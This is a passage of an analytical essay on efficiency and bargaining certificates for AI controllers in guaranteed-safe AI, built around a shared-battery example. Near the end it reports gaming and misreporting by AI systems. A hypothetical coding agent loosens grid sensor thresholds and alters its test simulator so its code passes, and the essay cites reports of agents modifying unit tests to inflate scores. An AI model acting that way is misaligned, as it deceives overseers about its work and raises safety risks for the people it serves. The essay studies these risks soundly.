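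Proving that no better policy exists is harder still when two operators split control. Suppose each district runs half of the battery, sees only its own meter, which reads high or low, and switches its half on or off every hour. A plan sets the switch for each of the 30 sequences of readings a district can see over four hours, so each district has 2³⁰, or about a billion, plans, which makes about 10¹⁸ pairs. One controller that saw both meters would need only about 70,000 inequalities, one for each joint history and action. That shortcut fails when control is split, because one district's best action after a given reading depends on what the other would do after readings the first cannot see. It is still easy to calculate what any given pair of plans achieves.

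### When the parties cannot share or randomise

Efficiency can be hard to prove for reasons other than partial observation. Suppose the districts must divide two portable generators. The first is worth 10 to each district, and the second is worth 6 to A and 5 to B. If A gets the first and B gets the second, their gains are (10, 5). The other three allocations give (6, 10), (16, 0) and (0, 15). Each leaves one district worse off, so (10, 5) is efficient.

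Like Wasteful among the four safe basic policies, (10, 5) has no weights that certify it. A lottery would beat it. If B gave up the second generator for a half chance of the first, the expected gains would be (11, 5). Without such weights, the checker has to consider the allocations one by one. That is easy with two generators, but 40 items allow about a trillion allocations.

*On the Complexity of Efficiency and Envy-Freeness in Fair Division* (de Keijzer, Bouveret and colleagues, 2009) proves that this difficulty is general. When each party values a bundle of indivisible goods at the sum of the goods' individual values, deciding whether a given allocation is Pareto-optimal is coNP-complete. A better allocation is a short proof that an allocation is inefficient. But unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false, some efficient allocations have no efficiency certificate,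 meaning a short, quickly checkable proof that they are efficient. A floor proof for the same allocation only requires adding up the values of the goods that one party receives.

Adding a fairness requirement puts the problem in a harder complexity class. An allocation is *envy-free* if no party would prefer another's bundle to its own. De Keijzer and colleagues show that deciding whether any allocation is both efficient and envy-free is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The problem combines a search over allocations with a proof, for each candidate, that no other allocation dominates it.

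Proving a limit on how much better another policy could be is much easier than proving that no better policy exists. With equal weights, the two generators are worth at most 10 + 6 = 16 to the districts together. The allocation (10, 5) scores 15, so neither district could gain more than 1 without a loss to the other. This check takes one comparison per good, even with 40 goods.

### Neural controllers

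So far the controller has been a table or a small program. If it is a neural network, even the constraint proofs become difficult. Ammann writes in the May 2026 thesis that directly proving a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be intractable. She sees more promise in neural certificates, where the AI trains a second network to serve as the proof. An example is a learned Lyapunov function, which assigns the system a number that falls as the system runs, so the system has to settle down. When a certificate fails, the plan is to store the counterexamples and use them in the next attempt.

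A learned certificate still has to hold at every point of a continuous space. One way to check is to divide the space into small boxes and bound both networks' outputs over each box. With 100 slices per quantity, three quantities give a million boxes and six give 10¹². Proving constraints for neural controllers therefore involves the same kind of growth that makes proving efficiency take so much computation for simpler controllers.

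If a monitor always switches the system to its backup controller in time, engineers can prove a harm limit from the monitor and the backup alone, without analysing the network. A useful floor on the districts' gains is harder to prove, because those gains depend on what the network does while it controls the system. An efficiency certificate needs such a floor to show that the chosen policy reaches the upper limit.

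The upper limit depends on the world model, the allowed actions and the weights assigned to the districts, not on the controller's network. If the operator retrains the network every month, each version needs new harm and floor proofs, but the districts can reuse the upper limit until the world model or the rules change. They could commission it before anyone has trained a controller. For neural systems, then, the part of an efficiency certificate that takes the most work may be one that a floor proof needs anyway.

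### Whether AI provers make the cost irrelevant

Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI can reply that the effort of finding certificates is a temporary problem because AI is getting better at it. Ammann acknowledges that the effort of proving things about software has historically scaled poorly with the software's size, but she expects AI tools to change that. She wants proof systems built for many AI agents to explore different proofs in parallel, with a fast checker running alongside them.

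The thesis offers only indirect evidence that this will happen for controllers. Engineers formally verified seL4, the core of an operating system, and it then withstood sustained attacks in tests on real systems, including a manned helicopter. This shows that verification can work on a real system, but it predates current AI. In a more recent test, Claude Opus 4.6 rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, which would take a human engineer an estimated 2 to 17 weeks, but the task was programming rather than proof. The thesis also cites two 2025 papers on AI systems that write formal mathematical proofs, one of them at olympiad level. Ammann lists how fast AI-assisted verification will spread beyond cybersecurity as an open question.

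The reply is strongest for fully observed systems. An AI can guess the upper limits, by training a network if necessary, and the checker will reject any that are too low. The AI can also look for a general argument that replaces a long list of inequalities. For example, it might prove once that each device contributes separately to the total, so that the million joint actions would not have to be checked. One method of checking requires 10¹² inequalities, but a cleverer proof could be far shorter.

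For indivisible goods, the length of the proof is an obstacle as well as the difficulty of finding it. If the conjecture behind de Keijzer and colleagues' result holds, some efficient allocations have no short certificate, so even a perfect prover could not find one. This is a worst-case result, and many practical allocations may have short proofs, but the districts could not count on getting one for theirs.

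For partially observed systems with no end date, the undecidability result holds however capable the AI becomes. For any checker the districts adopt that accepts only true claims, there will be efficient policies it can never confirm as efficient. An AI might still settle the question for the particular system the districts care about.

Engineers also have fewer options when the AI can't prove efficiency than when it can't prove a harm limit. To get a harm limit, they can train a different controller whose safety is easier to prove, as ARIA's founding thesis proposed. But the difficulty in proving efficiency may lie in the policies they did not choose, which retraining the controller won't simplify. They can then narrow the set of allowed policies until a proof becomes possible, or accept a proved limit on how far the controller falls short of efficiency.

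## Optimality when the world model is wrong or the parties disagree about it

A proved bound on a controller's inefficiency applies to the world model, which will be wrong in places because, for example, batteries age and people change their habits. Cautious modelling can protect a constraint proof against many such errors, but it does not protect an efficiency proof in the same way. Efficiency is also harder to prove when the parties disagree about how the world works.

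### Why caution protects a floor but not a ranking

The formal version of cautious modelling is a *sound abstraction*, a simplified model that allows at least every behaviour the real system has. In Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, if you translate a state of the real system into the simplified model and then take a step there, the possible results must include every result you could get by taking a step in the real system and then translating.

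Suppose a simplified model of a battery records the charge only in bands of ten percentage points, and the controller discharges the battery by five points an hour. After an hour, a battery that starts at 47% is at 42%, in the same band, while one that starts at 43% is at 38%, one band lower. Both starting charges are the same state in the model, so the model must allow both results. It therefore allows a run in which the charge drops a band every hour, twice as fast as the real battery discharges. Every real run has a counterpart in the model, so a proof that the charge in the model never falls below 20% also holds for the real battery.

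The extra runs affect some policies more than others. If a policy discharges ten points an hour, the real charge drops one band every hour, so the model is exact. A policy that discharges slowly looks much worse in the model than it is.

This can reverse the order of two policies. The flawed bargain, (6, 2), has a weighted gain (u_A + 2u_B) of 10, and the even mix has 12. Suppose the even mix discharges more slowly, and proofs in the simplified model guarantee a gain of at least 9 for the flawed bargain but only 7 for the even mix. Ranking by guaranteed gain then puts the flawed bargain first, although its actual gain is 2 lower. The guarantee of at least 9 is still true.

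A claim about real optimality also needs an upper limit on what any allowed policy can be worth. A sound abstraction can supply one because it includes every real possibility, so its best case is at least as good as the real one. If that limit is 13, the flawed bargain is at most 13 − 9 = 4 short of the best policy. The true shortfall is 2, so the bound is correct but loose. The even mix is optimal, but its proved gap is 13 − 7 = 6. Picking the policy with the smallest proved gap would therefore favor the flawed bargain over the even mix.

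Subtracting a worst case from a best case is too pessimistic when the same uncertainty affects every policy. Suppose the true gains could be up to 20% below the table's figures, by the same percentage for every policy. If the true gains are *s* times the table's, the even mix scores 12*s* and no allowed policy scores more, so it is efficient whatever *s* is. Subtracting the even mix's lowest possible score from the highest possible score of any allowed policy would still give a gap of 12 − 9.6 = 2.4. To avoid this, the proof has to compare policies under the same circumstances, as the harm formula in ARIA's founding thesis compares the AI with inaction within a single ω.

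Overestimating harm also hides waste. Suppose the simplified model predicts twice the true harm for every policy. As with a halved harm limit, the AI can then run the even mix only half the time, for gains of (3, 1.5). That policy could get an efficiency certificate, since no *provably* safe policy does better. The certificate would not show that the districts could safely have had twice those gains.

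A reader of davidad's 2022 plan explained in a comment that the plan uses a wide class of models because, for any policy that conceals something harmful, the class should contain a model in which the harm shows and the policy fails the worst-case test. Adding models makes the harm proofs more trustworthy, but it can only lower the proved floors and raise the proved upper limits, so the optimality gap gets wider.

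### Errors that add up

Modellers often can't be sure that their abstraction is sound. For that case, Dalrymple and colleagues offer the (1 − ε)ⁿ bound, which gave the minute-by-minute controller a guarantee of only about 59% over a year.

A similar but weaker result holds for optimality. If the model is right all year with probability 0.59, a policy's real expected gain can differ from the model's figure by up to 41% of the range of possible gains. If the weighted gain always lies between 0 and 12, the model's figure could be 4.9 too high for the chosen policy and 4.9 too low for a rival. A policy that is efficient in the model could therefore fall short in reality by 9.8 out of 12.

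*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves the general rule for systems that choose among candidates by predicting their results. If each prediction is off by at most δ, the chosen candidate is at most 2δ worse than the best one. The choice is certain to be right only if the best candidate leads the runner-up by more than 2δ.

The districts can't rely on such a lead, because when the AI may randomise, some other mixture always has almost the same payoffs as the even mix, and every point on the sloping edge has the same weighted gain. However small the possible model error, a policy that is exactly efficient in the model may not be exactly efficient in reality.

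Approximate efficiency is much less sensitive to model error. With a one-in-a-billion chance of error per step, the model goes wrong at some point in the year with probability of about 0.0005. The efficiency gap is then at most about £13,000 in weighted gain. The harm guarantee weakens more in proportion, because a proved limit of 0.001 becomes about 0.0015 in reality. The districts can fix that by requiring a proved limit of 0.0004 in the model, whereas exact efficiency leaves no room for a similar safety margin.

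These calculations assume that the model is equally reliable for every policy. A harm proof requires the model to be reliable only in the situations that the chosen policy brings about, which the operator can check by watching the system run. An efficiency proof compares the chosen policy with every alternative, so the model must also be reliable for policies that nobody has tried.

*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents two versions of a standard result, the simulation lemma, that illustrate the difference. The first bounds the error for any policy but requires the largest model error over all states and actions. The second uses the model's error on data collected by running one policy and adds a penalty for how much the evaluated policy differs from it. After years of running Wasteful, the operator would have good evidence about Wasteful and very little about All-to-B.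 Trying All-to-B for a month would help, but it would expose the districts to a policy whose harms the model predicts least reliably.

In both versions the bound grows with the square of how far ahead the controller plans, so planning twice as far ahead makes the bound four times as loose. The survey gives this as the reason some researchers run learned models for fewer than ten steps at a time. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel, 2024) shows that earlier bounds exaggerate how errors compound, so much that they are useless for controllers that plan far ahead. It replaces them with a tight bound, meaning that no smaller bound holds in general, so any further improvement has to come from a better model or from facts about the particular system.

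### When each party has its own model

The districts may not agree on a model. davidad's plan allows for this with a record of where stakeholders defer to each other and where they "agree to disagree" about the model.

Constraint proofs can work even when the parties disagree about the world model. If district A's engineers blame battery fires on heat and district B's blame them on damp, the AI can give each district a harm proof in that district's own model, so neither has to accept the other's theory.

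An efficiency certificate has to combine the two models because it covers both districts' gains at once. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, study this problem for an AI that serves several people with different beliefs. They compute each person's expected benefit using that person's own beliefs, then apply the usual test of Pareto optimality to the results.

In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole at 30. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when the cake is red and gives it to Bob when the cake is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

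A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's benefits after seeing the cake cannot let the cake's colour decide who gets all of it. With roughly equal weights it always splits the cake, and with very unequal weights it always gives the whole cake to the same person. Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal policy must instead multiply each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what the robot has observed. If the weights start out equal and the cake turns out red, they become 0.9 and 0.1, a ratio of 9 to 1. Giving Alice everything then scores 9 × 30 = 270, and splitting scores 9 × 20 + 20 = 200. A second such observation would make the ratio 81 to 1, while one that favoured Bob equally would restore it to 1 to 1. If Alice and Bob shared the same beliefs, their relative weights would never change.

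The districts can also use the battery to settle a bet. Suppose district A is 90% sure that the coming winter will be cold, B is 90% sure that it will be mild, and the weather does not affect what the battery earns. Under a *winter bet*, the AI runs All-to-A if the winter is cold and All-to-B if it is mild. By their own forecasts, A expects 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 and B expects 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. The even mix gives them only 6 and 3, so it is no longer efficient in Critch and Russell's sense. Every efficient policy now leaves one district with nothing in at least one kind of winter.

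Small differences in forecasting skill can add up to large effects. Suppose A gives a 55% chance to some event each day, B gives 50%, and A is right. After a year, the weights will typically have shifted in A's favour by a factor of about 6, and after ten years by a factor of tens of millions, at which point the AI would give B almost no weight. Critch and Russell note that such an arrangement lasts only if the parties remain willing to honour it after losing their bets.

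Floors limit how much each district stakes on its own forecast, so neither can lose everything. If A must get at least 4 and B at least 2 in every winter, the AI can give A 8 and B 2 in a cold winter, and 4 each in a mild one. A then expects 7.6 and B expects 3.8, each by its own forecast.

Combining the models also makes efficiency harder to prove. Critch and Russell show that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when it is optimal for a single imaginary problem, which starts with a hidden, weighted coin toss that decides whether A's model and interests apply or B's. The controller never sees the result, so even if each district's own model is fully observed, the combined problem is only partly observed, and efficiency is hard to prove for partly observed problems.

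A simpler design would give the AI one compromise model and one fixed compromise between the parties' interests, but economists proved decades ago that such an agent can't respect every unanimous preference of people who disagree about probabilities unless it follows one person and ignores the rest. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) describes their result and proves a similar one for more flexible kinds of preference. To avoid this problem, Critch and Russell give up the fixed compromise, and other researchers give up the demand to respect every unanimous preference.

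### Agreement for incompatible reasons

The case against respecting every unanimous preference is that people may agree only because at least one of them is mistaken. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) argues that this *spurious unanimity* gives society no reason to act. His argument doesn't assume that anyone is irrational, since each person may have good reasons that conflict with the others' reasons.

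Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and dying at −5. If each is at least 85% sure that he will win, each expects a gain of at least 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1, so both want to fight. At least one of them is wrong about his chances, but a rule that respects unanimity would still rank the duel above calling it off.

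The winter bet has the same flaw. If we count A's gains in units of £2 million and B's in units of £1 million, moving along the sloping edge trades one unit for one unit. A bet of one unit on a cold winter then gives each district an expected gain of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 units by its own forecast. Any policy that ignores the weather and gives both districts something therefore fails the efficiency test, because adding a small bet improves it by both districts' forecasts. The bet only moves money from the district that forecast badly to the one that forecast well, without producing any extra electricity or income.

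The test even rejects a policy with a one-unit bet, because a two-unit bet looks better. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), an earlier version of the same work, describes a Pareto-optimal policy as one that leaves no mutually attractive bet unsettled. An operator who required this kind of efficiency certificate would make the districts gamble as much as the rules allowed.

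A vote on how the AI should choose can be spurious too. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes a vote on whether to decide an amendment by a two-thirds rule. The amendment's supporters and opponents each believe that more than two-thirds of voters agree with them, so everyone votes for the rule, expecting to get the result they want.

Critch and Russell make a practical argument for the other side. They worry that countries that cannot agree on a policy for a shared AI system will race to build separate ones, with less time to make them safe. A policy that looks better to every party, even for incompatible reasons, makes sharing more attractive. This is a good reason to allow bets when the parties ask for them, but a weaker reason to withhold a certificate from parties who would rather not bet.

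### Restricting the efficiency test

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, propose a narrower test. One option counts as better than another only if everybody prefers it given their own beliefs, and some single belief would also lead everybody to prefer it. In their examples, a bet on whether oil will cost more than $100 a barrel fails because no single probability could make both sides want it. An investor's deal with a start-up founder passes, although the founder puts the chance of success at 90% and the investor at 30%, because both would want the deal at either figure.

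In the battery example, let *p* be a shared probability of a cold winter. The winter bet is worth 12*p* to A and 6(1 − *p*) to B. A prefers it to the even mix only if *p* is above one half, and B only if *p* is below one half. No shared value of *p* satisfies both conditions, so the bet does not count as an improvement on the even mix. Replacing Wasteful with the equal split at (4, 4) still counts as an improvement, since both districts prefer the equal split whatever the weather.

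The original certificate works unchanged for this test. In a cold winter or a mild one, every allowed policy satisfies u_A + 2u_B ≤ 12, and the even mix reaches 12 in both. A shared forecast gives a weighted average of the two winters, so no allowed policy can exceed 12 under any such forecast. The checker doesn't need either district's beliefs as input. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler consider this a practical advantage of their definition, because beliefs are hard to observe.

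| Policy | Harm proofs, each in the district's own model | Efficient by the districts' own forecasts | Efficient if improvements need a possible shared forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasteful | Pass | No | No |
| Even mix | Pass | No | Yes |
| Winter bet | Pass | Yes | Yes |

The narrower test does not forbid the winter bet, which the districts may still choose if they want it.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler instead require society to follow unanimous preferences only between options whose probabilities everybody agrees on. They prove that society's beliefs and utility must then be weighted combinations of its members' beliefs and utilities, respectively. With equal weights on the two forecasts, the AI would put the chance of a cold winter at 50%, and the winter bet would be worth (6, 3), the same as the even mix. This gives the AI one model to use in its proofs, but the theorem doesn't determine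 the weights on the forecasts. If the AI has to prepare the battery for either a cold winter or a mild one, its choice depends on those weights, so the districts will want to bargain over them.

Even agreement on probabilities can mislead. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses "complementary ignorance", in which people agree only because each lacks information that another has. Suppose the battery will catch fire if it has both a weak casing and a cooling fault. District A knows that the casing is weak and thinks a cooling fault 1% likely. District B knows about the cooling fault and thinks a weak casing 1% likely. Both put the risk of fire at 1%, but if they pooled their information, they would know that a fire is certain. Separate harm proofs also fail here, unless the modellers allowed for a fault in the unknown component without giving it a probability.

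Agreeing on a whole set of models does not remove the problem either. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) shows that unanimity can be spurious even among people who share the same set of beliefs. This could happen with the battery if each district ranks policies by their worst-case floors. Suppose both districts accept that the chance of a cold winter is somewhere between 30% and 70%, and must choose between the winter bet and a steady policy worth (4, 2). The bet's floors are 12 × 0.3 = 3.6 for A and 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 for B, so both districts prefer the steady policy. But A's floor uses a 30% chance of a cold winter, while B's uses a 70% chance. No single forecast makes the steady policy better for both, and any forecast between one-third and two-thirds makes the bet better for both. The paper's remedy is to make unanimity binding only among people who want the same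 things, but bargaining parties rarely do.

The parties would often benefit from sharing their evidence before anyone tries to certify efficiency. Critch's theorem assumes that they have already done so, and that each knows the other's beliefs and still disagrees. Critch suggests that a party might accept a lower weight in return for the other's information. District A could offer B a slightly larger share of the income in exchange for B's records of the cooling system. In the fire example, those records would be worth far more to A than the share it gave up.

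## Manipulation, disclosure and optimisation pressure

Sharing information can improve a bargain, but a district has a reason to distort its answers if they affect its share of the income. That is one argument for a framework that requires only constraint proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues do not make this argument, but one can reconstruct a case against optimality certificates from their demand that a system be able to satisfy its specification completely. An optimality certificate depends on figures that the parties can falsify and may want to keep private, and it gives people more inputs to get right. It also pushes the system to the edge of what the specification allows, where anything the specification leaves out is most at risk. The last objection is the most serious because it can threaten safety, while the others mostly threaten income.

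### False inputs

Suppose district B falsely claims that it could earn 2 without an agreement. Under Nash's rule, the bargain moves from (6, 3) to (4, 4), just as it would if B really had that fallback. The certificate for the new bargain is:

u_A/4 + (u_B − 2)/2 ≤ 2

This rearranges to u_A + 2u_B ≤ 12, the battery's usual upper limit, so the checker accepts it. The lie earns B £1 million a year and costs A £2 million.

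A district gains half a million a year for each extra million it claims as a fallback. If both exaggerate, the effects may cancel out. For example, if A claims 4 and B claims 2, the bargain stays at (6, 3). But if A claims 8 and B claims 4, no bargain is possible, because meeting both claims would take a weighted gain of 16. The AI could then supply a valid proof that the districts have nothing to agree on. The battery would stand idle, although honest reports would have earned the districts £9 million a year between them.

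False fallbacks affect only bargaining certificates. An efficiency certificate doesn't depend on the disagreement point, so (4, 4) is efficient even when a fallback is false. False utilities affect both kinds of certificate.

A party can gain by lying about its utilities even when everyone can see the money being divided. *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez, 2003) describes the known result that when two parties use Nash's rule to divide a single good, each does best to report the least risk-averse preferences it can, whatever the other reports. If the districts have £12 million to divide and both value every pound equally, Nash's rule gives each £6 million. If A instead dislikes risk, so that it takes four times the money to double A's benefit, the rule gives A only £4 million. A can recover the other £2 million by claiming that it doesn't mind risk.

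With several goods to divide, the outcome is harder to predict. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) treats the parties' reported preferences as moves in a game. For a class of rules that includes Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's, one equilibrium is the division that a market would reach if both parties had equal money. This division is normally efficient by the parties' true preferences, so lying need not cause waste. But it is an equilibrium under every rule in the class, so the choice of rule may matter little once both parties lie strategically.

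Lying is more likely to cause waste when the parties aren't sure that cooperation is worthwhile. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each privately know what a good is worth to them, when either might value it more. They proved that, without outside money, no trading procedure can secure every worthwhile trade while giving both sides a reason to be honest and leaving neither expecting a loss. The districts would face a similar problem if either might have a fallback good enough to make sharing pointless.

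Constraint proofs have the same problems, because a floor is also a claim about what a party needs. A floor of 5 for district B leaves A at most 2, whether or not B's need is real. If B says it won't take part for less than 4, and the selector gives B exactly its floor, each extra million B demands brings it a full million. That is twice what B would gain under Nash's rule by raising its claimed fallback by a million. So certifying a bargain does not create the incentive to exaggerate, and may weaken it. The certificate could still mislead people who read it as proof that the division is fair.

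The districts can remove some opportunities to lie by using measurable inputs. They could define each district's gain as its metered income and fix the disagreement point at an idle battery, which the world model already has to describe for the harm formula. Neither district would then have anything to report, but the calculation would also leave out real differences between them. If A could earn 4 with its own battery, the rule would offer A 6 instead of 8, and A might leave.

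### Disclosure

Each district can check its own harm proof without learning anything about the other's finances, but an optimality certificate covers everyone's gains. In the certificate for the even mix, u_A/6 + u_B/3 ≤ 2, the denominators are the two districts' gains. If A has a fallback worth 4, the certificate contains the term (u_A − 4)/4, and anyone can read the fallback from the numerator.

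A party can use what it learns from the certificate in the next negotiation. Suppose this year's bargain is (8, 2), and B learns from the certificate that A would accept anything above 4. Next year B can offer (4.2, 3.9) and refuse to discuss anything else. Two district councils might publish their accounts anyway, but companies that share a supply chain would reveal their margins, and tenants of a data centre would reveal how much they would pay for more computing power.

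Because Nash's rule doesn't depend on units, the parties can hide part of this. Each district can report its gain from every policy as a multiple of its gain under the proposed bargain. If that bargain is the even mix, A reports 0 for Idle, 0.5 for Wasteful, 2 for All-to-A and 0 for All-to-B, and B reports 0, 1, 0 and 2 in the same order. The totals are 0, 1.5, 2 and 2, so no safe basic policy exceeds the limit of 2. The checker sees how strongly each district prefers one policy to another, but no amounts in pounds. Neither district can check its half alone, because All-to-A scores 2 for A and stays within the limit only if B's score is 0.

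A cryptographic method called a *zero-knowledge proof* can hide more, because it convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Each district would publish a sealed version of its figures, which it could not change afterwards, and the AI would prove that the sealed figures satisfy the inequality for every allowed policy.

Such proofs can be quick to check, but producing one takes far more computation than the calculation it covers, by a factor that depends on the method and the problem. For the five comparisons in the battery example, the extra computation would hardly matter. For a controller with 100 million inequalities, the ordinary check might take about 15 minutes. If a zero-knowledge proof took a thousand times as long, it would take one computer about ten days. The districts could tolerate that if they had to do it only once for each world model, since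 they can reuse an upper limit when the operator retrains the controller.

Secrecy has other drawbacks. Somebody has to find the bargain before anyone can prove anything about it, so the districts must either trust the AI or its operator with their figures or use methods that compute on encrypted data, which take even more computation. The chosen policy also reveals something about the parties once it is running. Hidden figures are also harder to challenge: District A's engineers may know that B has no site for a battery of its own, but they can't object to a fallback they never see. Privacy therefore makes false inputs a bigger problem, and the districts may prefer to show their figures to an auditor they both trust.

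### More to trust, and the order of checks

A constraint proof already relies on a world model, a specification and a checker. An optimality certificate also needs each party's utilities, the set of allowed policies and the upper limits, and a bargaining certificate needs a disagreement point and a rule as well. A single mistake in any of these can lead the checker to approve a policy the districts did not want:

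| Input | Mistake | Policy that a valid certificate then supports |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities | A's gain under Wasteful appears as 9 instead of 3 | Wasteful |
| Disagreement point | B has a false fallback of 2 | A mix worth (4, 4) |
| Allowed policies | The harm limit is missing | Reckless |
| Allowed policies | All-to-B is missing | The flawed bargain, (6, 2) |
| Bargaining rule | The largest total replaces Nash's rule | All-to-A |

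The upper limits don't belong in the table, because the checker rejects any that are too low for the world model.

Supporters of optimality certificates have a good reply to this list, which is to check safety first and separately. The checker would test the harm limits, then any floors, and only then the claim that the policy is efficient or a Nash bargain. Reckless would fail the first test, whatever certificate came with it. The other mistakes in the table would cost either district at most £3 million a year compared with the true bargain, but all four of the resulting policies stay within the harm limits.

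For this to work, a good result on one check must not make up for a bad result on another. Suppose the operator gives each policy a single score, equal to its weighted gain minus 1,000 times the harm to each district. The even mix scores 12 − 1 = 11 and Reckless scores 40 − 20 = 20, so Reckless ranks higher. A multiplier of 12,000 would reverse the order, but the harm limit would then depend on someone choosing the right multiplier. With separate checks, a policy that exceeds the harm limit fails however large its gain.

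If the AI can't find an optimality certificate, the operator should still be able to run a policy that has passed the harm checks while the search continues. Requiring the certificate before running the battery would leave the districts with Idle whenever the proof was too hard, and Idle is less efficient than any of the mistakes in the table.

The order of checks gives less protection when the people who set the harm limits are under pressure to change them. The calculations behind an efficiency certificate make it easy to show, for example, that doubling the limit to 0.002 would raise the best available weighted gain from 12 to about 13.5. The districts may welcome knowing how much gain they give up by being cautious. But a district that expects most of the extra income and little of the harm will want to reconsider the limit every year.

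The order of checks also does not help with a hazard that nobody listed, because neither kind of proof covers it. An efficiency requirement can make the omission more dangerous.

### When the specification leaves something out

Suppose that a hospital outside both districts relies on the battery's spare charge during power cuts, that neither the harm limits nor the districts' gains account for the hospital, and that each tenth of the battery's capacity held in reserve lowers the weighted gain by 1. A policy that holds back three-tenths scores 9, the same as Wasteful. An efficiency certificate requires 12, so no policy with a reserve can have one. Constraint proofs don't protect the hospital either, since a selector can pass them while keeping no reserve. But they allow a cautious operator to keep one, which an exact efficiency requirement rules out.

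Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that this is a general tendency. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, all of which draw on limited resources, and a robot's goal includes only some of them. If the robot's optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the goal ends at its lowest possible value, because the robot can take resources from any missing attribute still above its minimum and use them for one that the goal includes.

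Their example is a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. The designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement. Suppose it starts with 2 each for revenue and engagement and about 6.8 each for diversity and well-being, a total of about 17.6. As the system moves resources towards its goal, the total first rises to 20, with each attribute at 5. It then falls to about 14.1, with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero. The early gains could easily persuade the designers that the goal was sound.

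Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which a robot that fully optimises an incomplete goal eventually pushes people's well-being below any given level. One is that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The other is that at least one attribute missing from the goal can fall far enough. The result holds for every incomplete goal of this kind, however the robot optimises.

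The theorem is about a robot that has reached the best possible value of its goal. An efficiency certificate proves something very similar, that no allowed policy improves on the chosen one for the goals on record. Requiring the certificate therefore brings the system close to the situation in which the theorem applies. The resulting damage depends on what the allowed policies can do. A battery controller can do little beyond running down a reserve, so the second condition probably fails. That condition is more likely to hold for an AI that can hire people, write software and move money.

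A goal can be dangerous even when it includes every attribute people care about. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies goals that agree with people's values almost everywhere. In one example, an AI controls two railway switches, and people value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. An AI that matches the first three values but puts the crash at 1 is right about 75% of the settings, and it will choose the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that, in a finite world where people consider no outcome perfect, allowing any error at all is enough to admit a goal whose full optimisation leads to the worst outcome. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, so a test that tolerates one mistaken setting in a million could still admit such a goal.

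These proofs show that bad goals can pass a test, but not that training is likely to produce them. If the specification's harm limits forbid crashes, and the checker tests this separately, the AI's mistaken value for a crash does no damage. The danger comes from outcomes that the AI values wrongly and the harm limits omit.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Under their assumptions, a sufficiently capable AI that fully optimises a fixed goal about outcomes does worse than one that acts at random, unless the goal contains an impractically large amount of information about people's preferences. They illustrate this with a coding agent that is rewarded for keeping power cuts on a grid low and for writing code that passes tests in a simulator. Many power cuts happen because protective equipment shuts down when a sensor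 reading crosses a threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds. It then alters the simulator so that its code still passes, and the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises.

The main theorem assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, but people's preferences have more structure than that. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to outcomes that fall into known groups of equal value, though they argue that this would not help their coding agent much. They leave other patterns to future work.

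AI systems have already done something similar to their example. Marklund and colleagues point to 2026 reports of agents that modified unit tests, the small programs that check whether code works, to raise their benchmark scores. Cross and colleagues cite 2025 research in which this kind of exploitation persisted even when an aligned model was supervising. These cases show that capable models find and use gaps in their scoring. They are weaker evidence about certificates, because a controller in guaranteed-safe AI should have no access to the checker or the world model. If that separation holds, the agent in the grid example could not alter the simulator, but it could still loosen the thresholds if the world model failed to predict the damage. Marklund and colleagues also observe that most known examples of reward hacking are harmless, and that designers can usually fix each one once they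 find it.

### Whether proof adds any pressure

Supporters of certificates can reply that the optimisation pressure comes from training rather than from proof. ARIA's founding thesis already called for controllers that outperform existing ones, and the AI in Dalrymple and colleagues' data-centre example trains for optimal allocation. If training maximises the districts' income, the battery will have no reserve whether or not anybody certifies the result. This is true of systems that developers would have optimised fully anyway. But without an exact efficiency requirement, a developer can stop training early or keep a controller close to methods that people have used for years. The requirement would reject either controller.

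Supporters can draw a better argument from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies. One remedy is to hold every unmentioned attribute at its starting value, so that a suitably chosen goal brings only real gains. For the battery, this would mean keeping the reserve where it is and then looking for the best policy. But the AI has to keep many things constant that nobody has listed.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to let people update the goal at regular intervals. Efficiency helps here. A robot that may waste resources could, in the worst case, destroy a great deal of an attribute its goal omits for a tiny gain in that goal, so people do best to switch it off at once. They therefore assume a robot that wastes nothing. It never moves to a state if another state would serve its goal as well while changing no attribute more and at least one attribute less. If its goal covers the attributes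 people currently care about most, small steps by such a robot are sure to make people better off. People must then revise the goal before the robot goes too far.

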